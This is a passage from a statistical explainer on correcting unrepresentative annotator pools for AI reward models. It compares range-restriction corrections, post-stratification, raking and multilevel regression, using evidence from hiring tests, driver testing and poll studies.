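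This correction also reduces precision. If 200 annotators each judge the pair once, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points for the pool's 66% and about 4.4 for the corrected 60%. The six-point correction has a standard error of 2.8 points. A real dataset contains thousands of pairs, most with a single label, so a developer could not fit a separate line for each and would have to assume that the trait has similar effects on similar prompts and responses.

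### The assumption shared with post-stratification

Post-stratification can produce the same 60%. The table divides people into five groups by their value on the trait, measured in standard deviations from the population mean. It uses the same averages, spread and slope as the example.

| Trait value | Share of group choosing A | Share of pool | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 80% | 4% | 5% |
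| −1 | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| 0 | 60% | 28.5% | 30% |
| +1 | 50% | 7% | 30% |
| +2 | 40% | 0.5% | 5% |

Weighting the groups' average preferences by their shares of the pool gives 66%, and weighting them by their shares of the population gives 60%. Weighting agrees with the range-restriction correction here because the group averages lie exactly on a line. The two methods always agree for a trait with only two values, such as having a degree or not, because a line can pass through any two points.

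With more groups, post-stratification and a straight-line fit can give different results. Suppose the top two groups chose A 60% of the time, so that the trait made no difference above the mean. The population share would then be 64%, but a straight line fitted to the pool would give 62.5%. Post-stratification would avoid this error but depend heavily on a few people. In a pool of 200, the top two groups contain 15 annotators, who would have to represent 35% of the population. The line uses everyone's labels to estimate what those groups prefer, but its accuracy depends on the relationship being linear.

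Both methods assume that annotators with a given trait value have the same preferences as everyone else with that value. In Case II, this is the second assumption, that selection acts on X alone. In post-stratification, it is ignorability within cells, the groups of people who share the same recorded traits. Suppose the pool is a tiny part of the population, and people outside it choose A ten percentage points less often than annotators with the same trait value. The true share choosing A would then be about 50%, but both methods would still give 60%, and we could not detect the error from the annotators' labels.

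*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016), a psychometrics paper, treats the performance of rejected applicants as missing data. In Cases II and III, whether an applicant's performance is missing depends on X or Z, and once X or Z is known, it does not depend on the performance itself. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random".

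Pfaffel and colleagues study yes/no outcomes, such as whether a student graduates. Earlier corrections for these outcomes needed the base rate, the share of all applicants who would succeed, which is usually unknown. In preference data, the base rate corresponds to the share of a population that would choose A. Pfaffel and colleagues estimate it by fitting a model to the people selected, filling in plausible outcomes for everyone else several times, and averaging the results. This requires a record of X for every applicant. For annotators, the distribution of traits in the target population could replace those records, and the calculation would then be close to the model-based forms of post-stratification.

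### Screening annotators for agreement

Testing whether candidates agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, amounts to selection on Y.

Dunbar and Linn include this case in their simulation with a true correlation of 0.60. Keeping the top half on Y reduced the correlation to 0.412, about as much as selection on X did. Unlike selection on X, it also flattened the regression line and raised its intercept. For normally distributed variables, the slope would fall from 0.60 to about 0.28 in standard units. Case II requires that selection does not change the slope, so applying it here with the spread of X would raise the correlation only to about 0.46.

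A researcher could swap X and Y in the formula, because selection on Y alone preserves the regression of X on Y. The formula would then recover 0.60, but it would require the standard deviation of Y in the whole population. For a choice between two responses, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the population choosing A. A researcher who knew it could already calculate how the population split between the two responses, though not which one was more popular.

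The effect on preference estimates can be severe. Suppose that everyone in the population in the table applies to be an annotator and the researchers prefer A. Their screening test passes every candidate who would choose A and half of those who would choose B. In the population, 60% choose A, but 75% of those who pass do. The test doubles the odds of choosing A at every trait value, so the share choosing A rises from 80% to 89% in the group at −2 and from 40% to 57% in the group at +2.

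Weighting the five groups back to their exact population shares changes the estimate from 75% to 74.5%. The correction removes almost none of the error because the screened pool already has nearly the right mix of traits. Screening has added log 2, or 0.69, to the reward gap between A and B within each group, and reweighting the groups cannot remove it. A developer that knew the two pass rates could subtract the 0.69, but to work out those rates it would need to know how the candidates who failed would have chosen.

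Test scores can supply part of this information if the developer keeps them for everyone who applied. The score then serves as Z in Case III. Among candidates with the same score, the decision to hire doesn't depend on their other preferences, so the developer can estimate how preferences vary with the score and extend the estimate to all applicants. With a strict cutoff, however, nobody below it has labeled training data, so the developer would be extending a line fitted to people who mostly agree with its researchers to people who mostly do not. The calculation would still leave out everyone who never applied.

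## Post-stratification, raking and multilevel models

Post-stratification corrects average preferences by changing how much each annotator counts. To use it, a developer must know what share of the annotator pool and what share of the target population fall into each cell.

### Weights and their cost

The weight for everyone in cell g is

w_g = P_g / p_g

where P_g is the cell's share of the target population and p_g is its share of the annotator pool. In the explanation that Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) give in *Worth Weighting?*, a person with a weight of 2 counts as two people and a person with a weight of 0.5 counts as half. Let y_i be 1 if annotator i chooses response A and 0 otherwise, and let ȳ_g be the share of annotators in cell g who choose A. The estimated share of the population that prefers A is then

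Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i = Σ P_g ȳ_g

In the earlier two-group example, group 1 makes up 80% of the pool and half of the population. Its members get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and members of group 2 get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Weighting lowers the average probability of choosing A from 0.62 to the correct 0.50, and the reward gap from 0.49 to 0.

This costs precision, because the estimate now leans on the few people in group 2. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

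n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

With 1,000 annotators, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 640. (This is the same as the earlier formula for unequal numbers of labels, which used each weight's share of the total.) According to the documentation for *balance*, the formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. They are related here, so 640 is only a rough estimate. It implies a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, while the exact figure is 1.8.

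Vandendijck, Faes and Hens warn in *Prevalence and Trend Estimation from Observational Data with Highly Variable Post-Stratification Weights* (2016) that the variance added by weighting can outweigh the reduction in bias. In the two-group pool, the unweighted average is off by 0.3 times the difference between the groups. If 1,000 annotators judge a pair that splits people about evenly, weighting reduces the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) only if the groups differ by more than about 4 percentage points. With 100 annotators, the threshold is 12.5 points.

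### Weights in the Bradley-Terry loss

Survey analysts can use weights in a regression by multiplying each observation's log-likelihood by its weight, as Gelman (2007) describes in *Rejoinder*. The Bradley-Terry loss is a negative log-likelihood, so the same step gives

Loss = − (1 / Σ w_i) Σ_i (w_i / N_i) Σ_j log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where the inner sum runs over the N_i comparisons that annotator i supplied. Gelman admits to not really knowing what a weighted logistic likelihood is supposed to represent. For preference data it has a fairly clear meaning: it estimates the ordinary loss that the developer would have got by asking the whole target population. For a single pair, the best score gap is now the log-odds of the weighted average, Σ P_g ȳ_g.

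Dividing by N_i gives each person equal influence before weighting, a rule that Sana and colleagues call "one person, one voice". Without this division, the correction can overshoot. If members of group 2 each label twice as much as members of group 1, weights based on head counts give group 2 two thirds of the total, and the average falls to 0.43. Basing the weights on each group's share of the labels would correct the balance between groups, but one prolific annotator could still dominate a cell. The drawback of dividing by N_i is that the only label from someone who quit after one comparison counts as much as all 100 labels from someone who stayed.

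When annotators write their own prompts, giving some annotators more weight also gives more weight to the subjects they ask about. A developer who wants to keep the mix of prompts fixed would have to adjust for that separately.

The weights can also have little effect on a neural network. They affect how the ideal fit balances conflicting labels on the same pair, but most pairs have only one label, and a large network may be able to fit nearly all of them. Once it ranks every training pair as its annotator did, there are no conflicting labels left to balance. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded over repeated passes if the network could separate the training data. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*,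 traces the problem to losses such as the logistic loss, which Bradley-Terry training uses.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weighting, the network took 183 steps to tell the two rare digits apart. With weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same result. These experiments weighted classes of images, not people, but they give developers a reason to stop reward-model training early and to check whether the weights changed the scores.

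### Raking to marginal totals

Developers often know the population's totals for age and for education but not for combinations of the two. Raking needs only the separate totals. As Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) explain in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, it adjusts the weights repeatedly until the weighted sample matches those totals. An analyst scales the weights to match the age totals and then the education totals. The second adjustment usually disturbs the first, so the analyst repeats both until the weights settle.

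Suppose 80% of an annotator pool is under 50, 80% has a degree, and the two traits are unrelated. In the population, half of people are under 50 and half have degrees, but people under 50 are more likely to have one.

| Cell | Share choosing A | Share of pool | Share after raking | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 70% | 64% | 25% | 35% |
| Under 50, no degree | 70% | 16% | 25% | 15% |
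| 50 and over, degree | 70% | 16% | 25% | 15% |
| 50 and over, no degree | 30% | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The unweighted pool chooses A 68% of the time. Raking lowers this to 60%, but the population figure is 56%. Raking corrects the age and education totals but still gives older people without degrees too little weight, because age and education are not associated in the pool and raking preserves that lack of association.

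The mistake would be harmless if the effects of the two traits added up. If being 50 or over and having no degree each lowered support for A by 20 points, raking would give the correct answer of 50%. Raking fails in the table because only people with both traits differ from the rest. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) cites pollsters' failure to adjust for combinations of education, race and region as a leading explanation for the errors in state polls before the 2016 US election.

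Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, proposes reporting every answer consistent with the known totals. In the example, older people without degrees could make up anywhere from 0% to 50% of the population, so the share choosing A could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. For larger tables, linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the two ends of the range. A wide range means that the result depends heavily on how common each combination is assumed to be.

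### Extreme weights and empty cells

If the developer in this example knew the full population table, post-stratification would give the right answer, 56%. But each older annotator without a degree would have a weight of 8.75, and 1,000 annotators would have an effective sample size of only 283. Weights can be even larger in practice. Vandendijck and colleagues weighted an online flu survey with 4,551 participants by age alone, and the weights ranged from 0.46 to 35.70.

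Analysts often trim such weights by setting a maximum and raising the other weights to keep the total the same. With a maximum of 5, the effective sample size in the example rises to 583, but the estimate moves back up to 62%. Vandendijck and colleagues note that the choice of maximum is mostly ad hoc. Analysts can also merge small cells with similar ones. Merging the two older cells would give 66%, because the older annotators with degrees would outvote those without.

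Weighting cannot correct for a cell that has no annotators, and the number of empty cells grows as a developer records more traits. In a poll of 2,062 people, Ben-Michael and colleagues consider eight traits, which form 12,347 possible cells. The cells with at least one respondent cover less than a quarter of the population. Their method matches the population total for each trait exactly and the totals for combinations of traits approximately.

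### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

MRP deals with small and empty cells by replacing each cell's raw average with a prediction. It has three steps.

1. **Fit a model to the sample.** *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyzes a textbook example, on support for same-sex marriage in five US polls from 2004. The model is a logistic regression with effects for race and sex, age, education, age combined with education, state, region and poll. It also includes state-level measures of religion and of the vote for John Kerry.
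2. **Predict the outcome in every cell**, including cells with no respondents.
3. **Average the predictions by population share.** The same-sex marriage analysis takes these shares from a 5% sample of individual census records.

The model estimates how much cells differ and pulls the less certain ones toward the rest, which statisticians call partial pooling. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives an approximate formula for the simplest version:

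estimate for cell g = (ȳ_g + δ_g ȳ) / (1 + δ_g), with δ_g = σ² / (n_g τ²)

Here ȳ is the average for the whole pool, n_g is the number of annotators in the cell, σ² is the variance of choices within a cell, and τ² is the variance of the true averages between cells. Suppose 62% of the pool chooses A, σ² is 0.24 and τ is 0.15. If one of four annotators in a cell chooses A, the estimate for that cell is 52%, compared with a raw share of 25%. If 25 of 100 annotators choose A, the estimate is 29%.

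A model that includes traits pulls each cell's estimate toward the prediction for people with those traits. If older people and people without degrees both tend to choose A less often, the model will predict a low rate of choosing A for older people without degrees, even if the pool includes no such people.

Partial pooling lowers variance but adds some bias. In its simple form, it pulls the estimates for small cells toward the average of the unrepresentative pool. Si shows that the resulting population estimate can be biased even where ordinary post-stratification would not be, and that it approaches the unweighted average when cells are very small. Including traits that predict preferences well reduces this bias.

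Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, shows that for a simple linear model, shrinking the cell averages is roughly the same as shrinking the weights:

w_g ≈ λ_g (P_g / p_g) + (1 − λ_g), with λ_g = 1 / (1 + δ_g)

A cell with many annotators keeps nearly its full weight, while one with few gets a weight closer to 1. The shrinkage also depends on how much the groups disagree about the question. The best weights for a political prompt may therefore differ from those for a prompt about recipes, so a reward loss that gives each annotator one fixed weight may not suit both.

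### A reward model for each group

The counterpart of MRP for preference data is a reward model that takes the annotator's group as an input:

r(prompt, response, group) = shared score + adjustments for the group's traits

The developer would train the model on each annotator's labels and traits, and penalize large adjustments so that groups with few labels stay close to the shared score. Because the model can score any response for any group, it can predict a group's preferences in comparisons the group never made. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), the paper on HUMAINE, uses a similar structure to score whole chatbots.

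The developer then has to combine the groups, and the order of operations matters. One method converts each group's score gap into a probability and averages the probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ P_g σ(r_g(A) − r_g(B))

The other method averages the scores themselves. In the earlier example, where 80% of people lean toward A and 20% strongly prefer B, the first method gives a reward gap of 0.09 in favor of A, and the second gives −0.42, which favors B.

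The first method estimates the quantity sought, because ordinary training on the target population's labels would pool people's choices and so average probabilities. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) uses the same order, fitting a model to the logarithm of mobility and converting each cell's prediction back to the original scale before averaging.

Another drawback of averaging group scores is that the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If no recorded trait separates the 80% from the 20%, they form one cell with a score gap of 0.09. If a new survey question separates them, the average score gap becomes −0.42, although nobody's preferences have changed. The average probability is 52% in both cases.

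The developer could recover one score per response by training an ordinary reward model on the original response pairs, with the averaged probabilities as labels. This would keep the compromise that ordinary training makes between pairs, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise describes that compromise as an approximation to Borda count. The weighted loss averages probabilities automatically and needs no separate conversion.

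Shirali and colleagues, who favor averaging the scores, show how the two approaches can differ. They used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated a reward for each of the four possible answers within each political group. Borda count ranked the third answer first, although every group ranked it second or third. The average reward was highest for the fourth answer, "not at all likely".

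A developer who wanted to rank models by the average strength of individual preferences would need data in which the same person repeats comparisons on the same task. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove this in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* The number of repeats must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. In the Arena data they describe, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

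### What the corrections assume

According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, post-stratification is unbiased if annotators have the same average preference as others in their cell (ignorability within cells) and people in every cell have some chance of becoming annotators. For a reward model, ignorability has to hold on every kind of prompt where the developer relies on the correction. Recording more traits makes ignorability more plausible but leaves fewer annotators in each cell.

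The earlier covariance formula shows what remains if ignorability fails. With ρ as the expected number of labels from a person and y as that person's probability of preferring A, weighting by cell leaves

error after weighting = Σ P_g Cov_g(ρ, y) / E_g[ρ]

where the covariance and expectation are taken within cell g. (If each annotator counts equally, ρ is the chance of becoming an annotator.) Post-stratification removes the error due to the mix of cells and leaves the error due to who volunteers within them.

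These two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the mix of groups inflates support for A by 12 points, but within each group the annotators choose A 8 points less often than their peers. The raw average is then 4 points too high, and weighting makes it 8 points too low. Si calculates that weighting always reduces the total error if the two errors have the same sign, or if the error from the mix is more than twice as large as the error within groups. Researchers cannot tell from the annotators' labels which case applies.

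MRP can make a prediction for an empty cell, but that prediction depends on the model's assumptions. None of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey was 65 or older, so a model of their preferences could only extrapolate to that age group from younger people.

### The choice of target population

Every formula in this section takes the population shares P_g as given. These shares depend on the target population, so the same labels can support opposite conclusions for different targets. The table applies made-up shares to the two-group pool.

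| Target population | Group 1's share | Weights for groups 1 and 2 | Average probability of choosing A | Reward gap | Effective size of 1,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product's users | 70% | 0.875 and 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 941 |
| National adults | 50% | 0.625 and 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 640 |
| World population | 20% | 0.25 and 4 | 0.38 | −0.49 | 308 |

Marbach notes that even for a country's adult population, privacy rules limit which combinations of variables statistical agencies publish for small areas, and that censuses rarely record the strongest predictors of opinion, such as party identification.

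If the target population is a product's users, the developer must also decide whether to count people or conversations. Someone who uses a chatbot all day counts once under the first rule and perhaps hundreds of times under the second. The people a system affects can also differ from its users. For example, a hiring assistant affects job applicants who may never use it, and nobody has a list of those applicants or their traits.

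Adjusting to the world population would require a population table that combines country with age, education and any other traits used. If none exists, analysts can build one by multiplying separate totals, which assumes that the traits are independent. The study of mobile phone mobility did this to fill 3,282 cells covering 6.2 million people. The assumption was safe there because the study measured socioeconomic status by district, so men and women in the same district had the same value. It is less safe for education, which differs by age and sex, and by different amounts in different countries.

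Raking a survey to the known totals avoids assuming that traits are independent, but the survey must have the right associations between them. According to Marbach, analysts often borrow these associations from a national sample, apply them to every region, and ignore the resulting uncertainty. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) also says that using estimated cell counts generally makes the final estimates more variable.

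Country should be one of the traits used to match a panel to a population if preferences differ between countries. Sana and colleagues matched a panel to US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion, but drew it from annotators in several countries. That panel represents US adults only if people with the same seven traits have the same preferences wherever they live.

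## How the corrections performed when the true answer was known

Researchers can check a correction if they have data on the people who would normally be missing. Occasionally they have it because an institution admitted everyone, whatever their test score. More often, researchers take a complete dataset, hide part of it, and see whether the correction recovers the original result. Pollsters can compare their corrected estimates with a later election result or official count.

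### Hiding part of a complete dataset

Dunbar and Linn describe a 1985 study by Booth-Kewley of seven Navy technical schools. The students had taken a battery of aptitude tests, and the outcome was the number of days each needed to finish the course. Booth-Kewley calculated the correlations for everyone who finished, then for only the top 90% on the school's selection score, then the top 80%, and so on down to 10%. Lawley's formula, which handles several variables at once, usually came closest to the full-group correlations. Case II was somewhat worse, and the uncorrected correlations were worse still. Both formulas often overcorrected, perhaps because of how completion times were distributed. The study was also an easier test than a real application, since the "full" group contained only people the Navy had already admitted who had finished the course.

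A simulation can show which broken assumption causes the error. In a 1982 study, Dunbar always selected people on a third variable, Z. He then applied Case II, which ignores Z, and Case III, which uses it. The table gives the average error of each on Fisher's z scale, a transformation of the correlation. On this scale, an error of −0.10 means that a true correlation of 0.50 would be estimated as 0.42.

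| How Y depends on X and Z | Case II, top half kept | Case II, top 10% kept | Case III, top half kept | Case III, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, constant scatter | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Flatter at the extremes | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Less scatter at the extremes | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Flatter and less scattered at the extremes | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.09 |

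Case II's estimates were too low in every row, including the first, where the relationship was exactly what the formula assumes. Case III's estimates were nearly right whenever half the people remained, whatever the shape of the relationship. When only the top 10% remained, the shape affected the accuracy of even Case III a good deal. Dunbar got similar results when the chance of selection rose gradually with Z, as it might when people select themselves.

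Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, found the same pattern in a simulation of medical school admissions. They selected simulated applicants on the sum of a test score and school grades, with a true correlation of 0.60 between the test and later success. Case II underestimated this correlation by 0.07 when the school admitted 30% of applicants and by 0.14 when it admitted 10%. Case III, using the sum, had an average error of no more than 0.02.

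Real data can violate the distribution and selection assumptions at once. In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman (1983) used test scores from 913 schoolchildren to build six datasets in which the relationship was curved, unevenly scattered or both. They selected pupils partly or wholly on a second test and applied Case II to the first. The corrected correlation was off by as much as 21% of its true value when 80% of the pupils were kept, and by as much as 37% when 70% were kept.

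In five of the six datasets, the corrected figure was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, it was further away in almost every case. The outcome in that dataset rose more steeply and varied less around the curve among high-scoring pupils, so the relationship was much stronger in the selected group than in the rest, and the formula applied that stronger relationship to everyone. The same could happen with annotators. If education shapes preferences more among people who take online work than among people who don't, a correction will exaggerate education's effect in the population.

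### Letting everyone through

*A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range* (Wiberg and Sundström, 2009) describes a case from Thorndike's 1949 textbook in which the US Air Force let everyone who took its selection test into training, regardless of score. The test's correlation with later performance was 0.64 in the whole group, but only 0.18 among the people the Air Force would normally have admitted.

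The Case II formula would probably not have closed that gap. It would raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.64 only if K, the ratio of the full group's standard deviation to the selected group's, were about 4.6. Keeping only the top 5% of a normal distribution gives a K of 2.7, which would raise the correlation to 0.44.

Wiberg and Sundström's own study is a cleaner test. Swedish learner drivers normally have to pass a theory test before taking the practical one. For six months in 2006, the Swedish Road Administration let learners at six test centers take the practical test whatever their theory result. The study covers 2,254 people, of whom 1,535 had passed the theory test. It compares their theory scores with the number of shortcomings the examiner found in their driving, so a negative correlation means people with higher theory scores tended to drive better.

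The correlation was −0.28 for everyone and −0.12 for those who passed. Selection depended only on the theory score, as Case II requires. With a K of 2.06, Case II corrected the correlation among those who passed to −0.24. This recovers three quarters of the difference, and the remaining 0.04 is less than one standard error (roughly 0.05, based on the sample size and K).

They also tried a missing-data method, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which predicts the missing practical results from theory scores, re-estimates the relationship, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It gave −0.28, exactly the right answer, but this may be because two errors canceled. The software placed every missing result on the regression line, without the scatter of real results, and Pfaffel and colleagues warn that filling in data this way exaggerates correlations. The published standard deviations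 imply that this flaw alone would turn Case II's −0.24 into about −0.29.

### A yes/no outcome

The simulations by Pfaffel and colleagues are the closest psychometric test to preference data, because they used a yes/no outcome, like a choice between two responses. They generated 5,000 datasets of 500 applicants for each condition, varying the strength of the relationship and the share of applicants who would succeed. They hid the outcomes of everyone outside the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

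Thorndike's formulas were less accurate than multiple imputation, the researchers' own method of filling in the missing outcomes. When selection acted on X and the outcome was naturally yes/no, such as graduating, the mean squared error of Case II was 2 to 10 times that of imputation. Imputation had the larger average bias only when 90% of the outcomes were missing. For preference data, this favors modeling the probability of a choice directly rather than correcting a correlation.

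Imputation also estimates the base rate (for preference data, the share of the population choosing A). The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of this estimate when selection acted on X and success meant passing a cutoff on a continuous scale. The last column shows the calculated error expected from a random subset of the same size.

| Share of the 500 applicants with known outcomes | Typical error after correction | Typical error of a random subset |
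|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.7 points | 6 points |
| 30% | 9.0 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 4.7 points | 2 points |
| 70% | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

At 30% and above, the estimates were right on average, so nearly all of this error is noise. At 10%, they were also about 7 points too high. Pfaffel and colleagues advise caution when more than 70% of the outcomes are missing.

In the simulation, the missing people all had lower values of X than the people observed, so the model had to extrapolate. An annotator pool with nobody over 65 has the same problem for age, however large it is. A pool that includes every kind of person avoids the problem, even though it is far less than 10% of any population. The simulated outcomes were also missing at random. Pfaffel and colleagues note that this condition fails when people remove themselves for unmeasured reasons.

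### The dispute over hiring tests

For most hiring tests, nobody knows the correlation in the full group. Industrial psychologists call the correlation between a test and later job performance its validity. For two decades, their standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that many of these figures are too high because researchers corrected for more range restriction than had occurred.

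| Hiring method | Validity in 1998 | Validity in 2022 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | Smaller estimate of range restriction |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | Smaller estimate of range restriction |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | New studies, and a correction dropped |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | New studies, and a correction dropped |
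| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | New studies |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | New studies |

Their argument depends on where K comes from. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hired, so both standard deviations are available. In a concurrent study, the employer tests people who already work there, so nobody knows how much the applicants' scores would have varied. Typically, about 80% of validity studies are concurrent. Researchers who pooled many studies usually took K from the few that reported it and applied it to all of them. For example, a 2003 analysis of European studies had a K for only 20 of its 120 studies, and 78% of the studies had tested current employees. The average K was 1.61, and corrections for range restriction and for errors in measuring performance raised the validity of cognitive tests from 0.29 to 0.62.

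Those employees had got their jobs through some other method, Z, such as an interview. Selection on Z shrinks only the part of the variance of test scores that goes with Z:

1 / K² = 1 − ρ² (1 − 1 / K_Z²)

where ρ is the correlation between Z and the test among applicants. If an employer hires the top 30% on Z, K_Z is 1.94. With a ρ of 0.50, K is only 1.11, while with a ρ of 0.90 it is 1.57. Sackett and colleagues could find no correlation much above 0.50 between different types of hiring method, so they conclude that K in concurrent studies is usually below 1.1. When the true K is unknown, they would rather make no correction and accept a small underestimate.

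They also have evidence that guesses about K can be badly wrong. American colleges offered places to an average of 62% of applicants. If colleges had based those offers only on the SAT, K would have been 1.54, but the actual average across 174 colleges was 1.2. The old figure of 0.51 for cognitive tests relied on a K of 1.5, which Hunter obtained by pooling workers from many jobs as a stand-in for applicants. A later set of 264 comparable studies gave a K of 1.06.

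Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute each step. They argue that ρ could plausibly be as high as 0.90, that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is common, and that using Case IV led Sackett and colleagues to understate the effect of range restriction. Probably the best argument on this side comes from Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), who argue in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that missing information about range restriction does not mean there was none. Leaving a correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming that K is exactly 1 for every test and job. They cite earlier research in which K for cognitive tests was around 1.4, and large reviews that found similar correlations in predictive and concurrent studies. In place of the missing figure, they suggest the standard deviation among applicants nationally,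 reduced somewhat because people who apply for the same job resemble one another.

The range of employees' scores can also narrow after hiring, because employers dismiss some workers during probation and promote excellent ones out of the job (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023, *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*). Annotator pools lose people in much the same way.

In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues reply that they support correction whenever the necessary information exists. They object to it in pooled analyses of studies that don't say how employees got their jobs. They accept that severe restriction can occur but consider it uncommon. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* (2023), they describe restriction in concurrent studies as "often negligible".

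Newer data have lowered the figure for cognitive tests further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation with job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for errors in measuring performance and, in the predictive studies only, for range restriction. The figure also depends on how performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reanalyzes some of Hunter's data and reports a validity of 0.49 against hands-on tests of job skills but 0.27 against supervisors' ratings, neither corrected for range restriction.

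In *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing*, Fine (2025) gave the same assessment to 5,822 existing customers and new applicants at two large financial institutions. The applicant groups had no range restriction. The assessment predicted the outcome about equally well in both groups, and correcting the existing customers' figures would probably have made them too high. This supports Sackett and colleagues, although it is only one study, and its subjects were bank customers rather than job applicants.

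The argument continues in *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025), which holds that correcting some hiring methods but not others makes comparisons between them misleading. It recommends correcting all of them thoughtfully and using sensitivity analyses to show how much the answer depends on assumptions. Several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

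Sackett and colleagues seem right that a K from one kind of study should not be applied to another kind. The correct K is harder to determine, because most of the original studies never recorded it. An AI developer has the same problem with screening scores that nobody kept, but not with traits that a census records.

Leaving an estimate uncorrected is also less safe for preferences than for hiring tests. Range restriction usually makes a hiring test look less useful than it is, so its uncorrected validity is likely to be too low. The uncorrected share of annotators who choose response A could be too high or too low, so not correcting it isn't a cautious choice.

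### Polls and surveys with a known answer

Survey researchers have had more chances to compare a corrected average with the truth. The most encouraging result comes from the 2012 US presidential election. In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), Wei Wang, David Rothschild and colleagues analyzed daily polls of Xbox users, with about 750,000 interviews from 346,000 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a clear victory for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

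The researchers corrected the polls with MRP. They divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party identification, ideology and 2008 vote, and took each cell's population share from the 2008 exit poll. The day before the 2012 election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within about one percentage point of the result. The median error for individual states was 1.8 points.

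This case was favorable for correction because there were so many interviews that even groups that rarely play Xbox games supplied some data. More importantly, a person's party, ideology and previous vote strongly predict their next vote, so Xbox users could not differ much from other voters with the same traits. The study also appeared after the result was known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

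Corrections did much less for a broader set of questions. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Andrew Mercer, Arnold Lau and Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center compared answers from more than 30,000 interviews with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The interviews came from three companies whose respondents had volunteered to take surveys. Without weights, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. The researchers tried raking, matching, weights based on each person's estimated chance of being in the sample, and combinations of these, with samples of up to 8,000. None brought the average error below 6 points, so at least 70% of the original error remained.

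The choice of traits to weight on mattered more than the choice of weighting method. One set of weights used age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. A second set added party identification, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian, and it generally did better, especially on questions about politics. Simple raking with the longer list performed nearly as well as the more elaborate methods. A developer choosing between a better statistical model and a few more questions for annotators should probably add the questions.

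Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show that a large sample does little to prevent bias. Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received at least one dose by May 2021.

| Survey | Responses | Main traits used in weighting | Overestimate of vaccination |
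|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age and gender | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, race, ethnicity and education | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a week | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and others | About 4 points |

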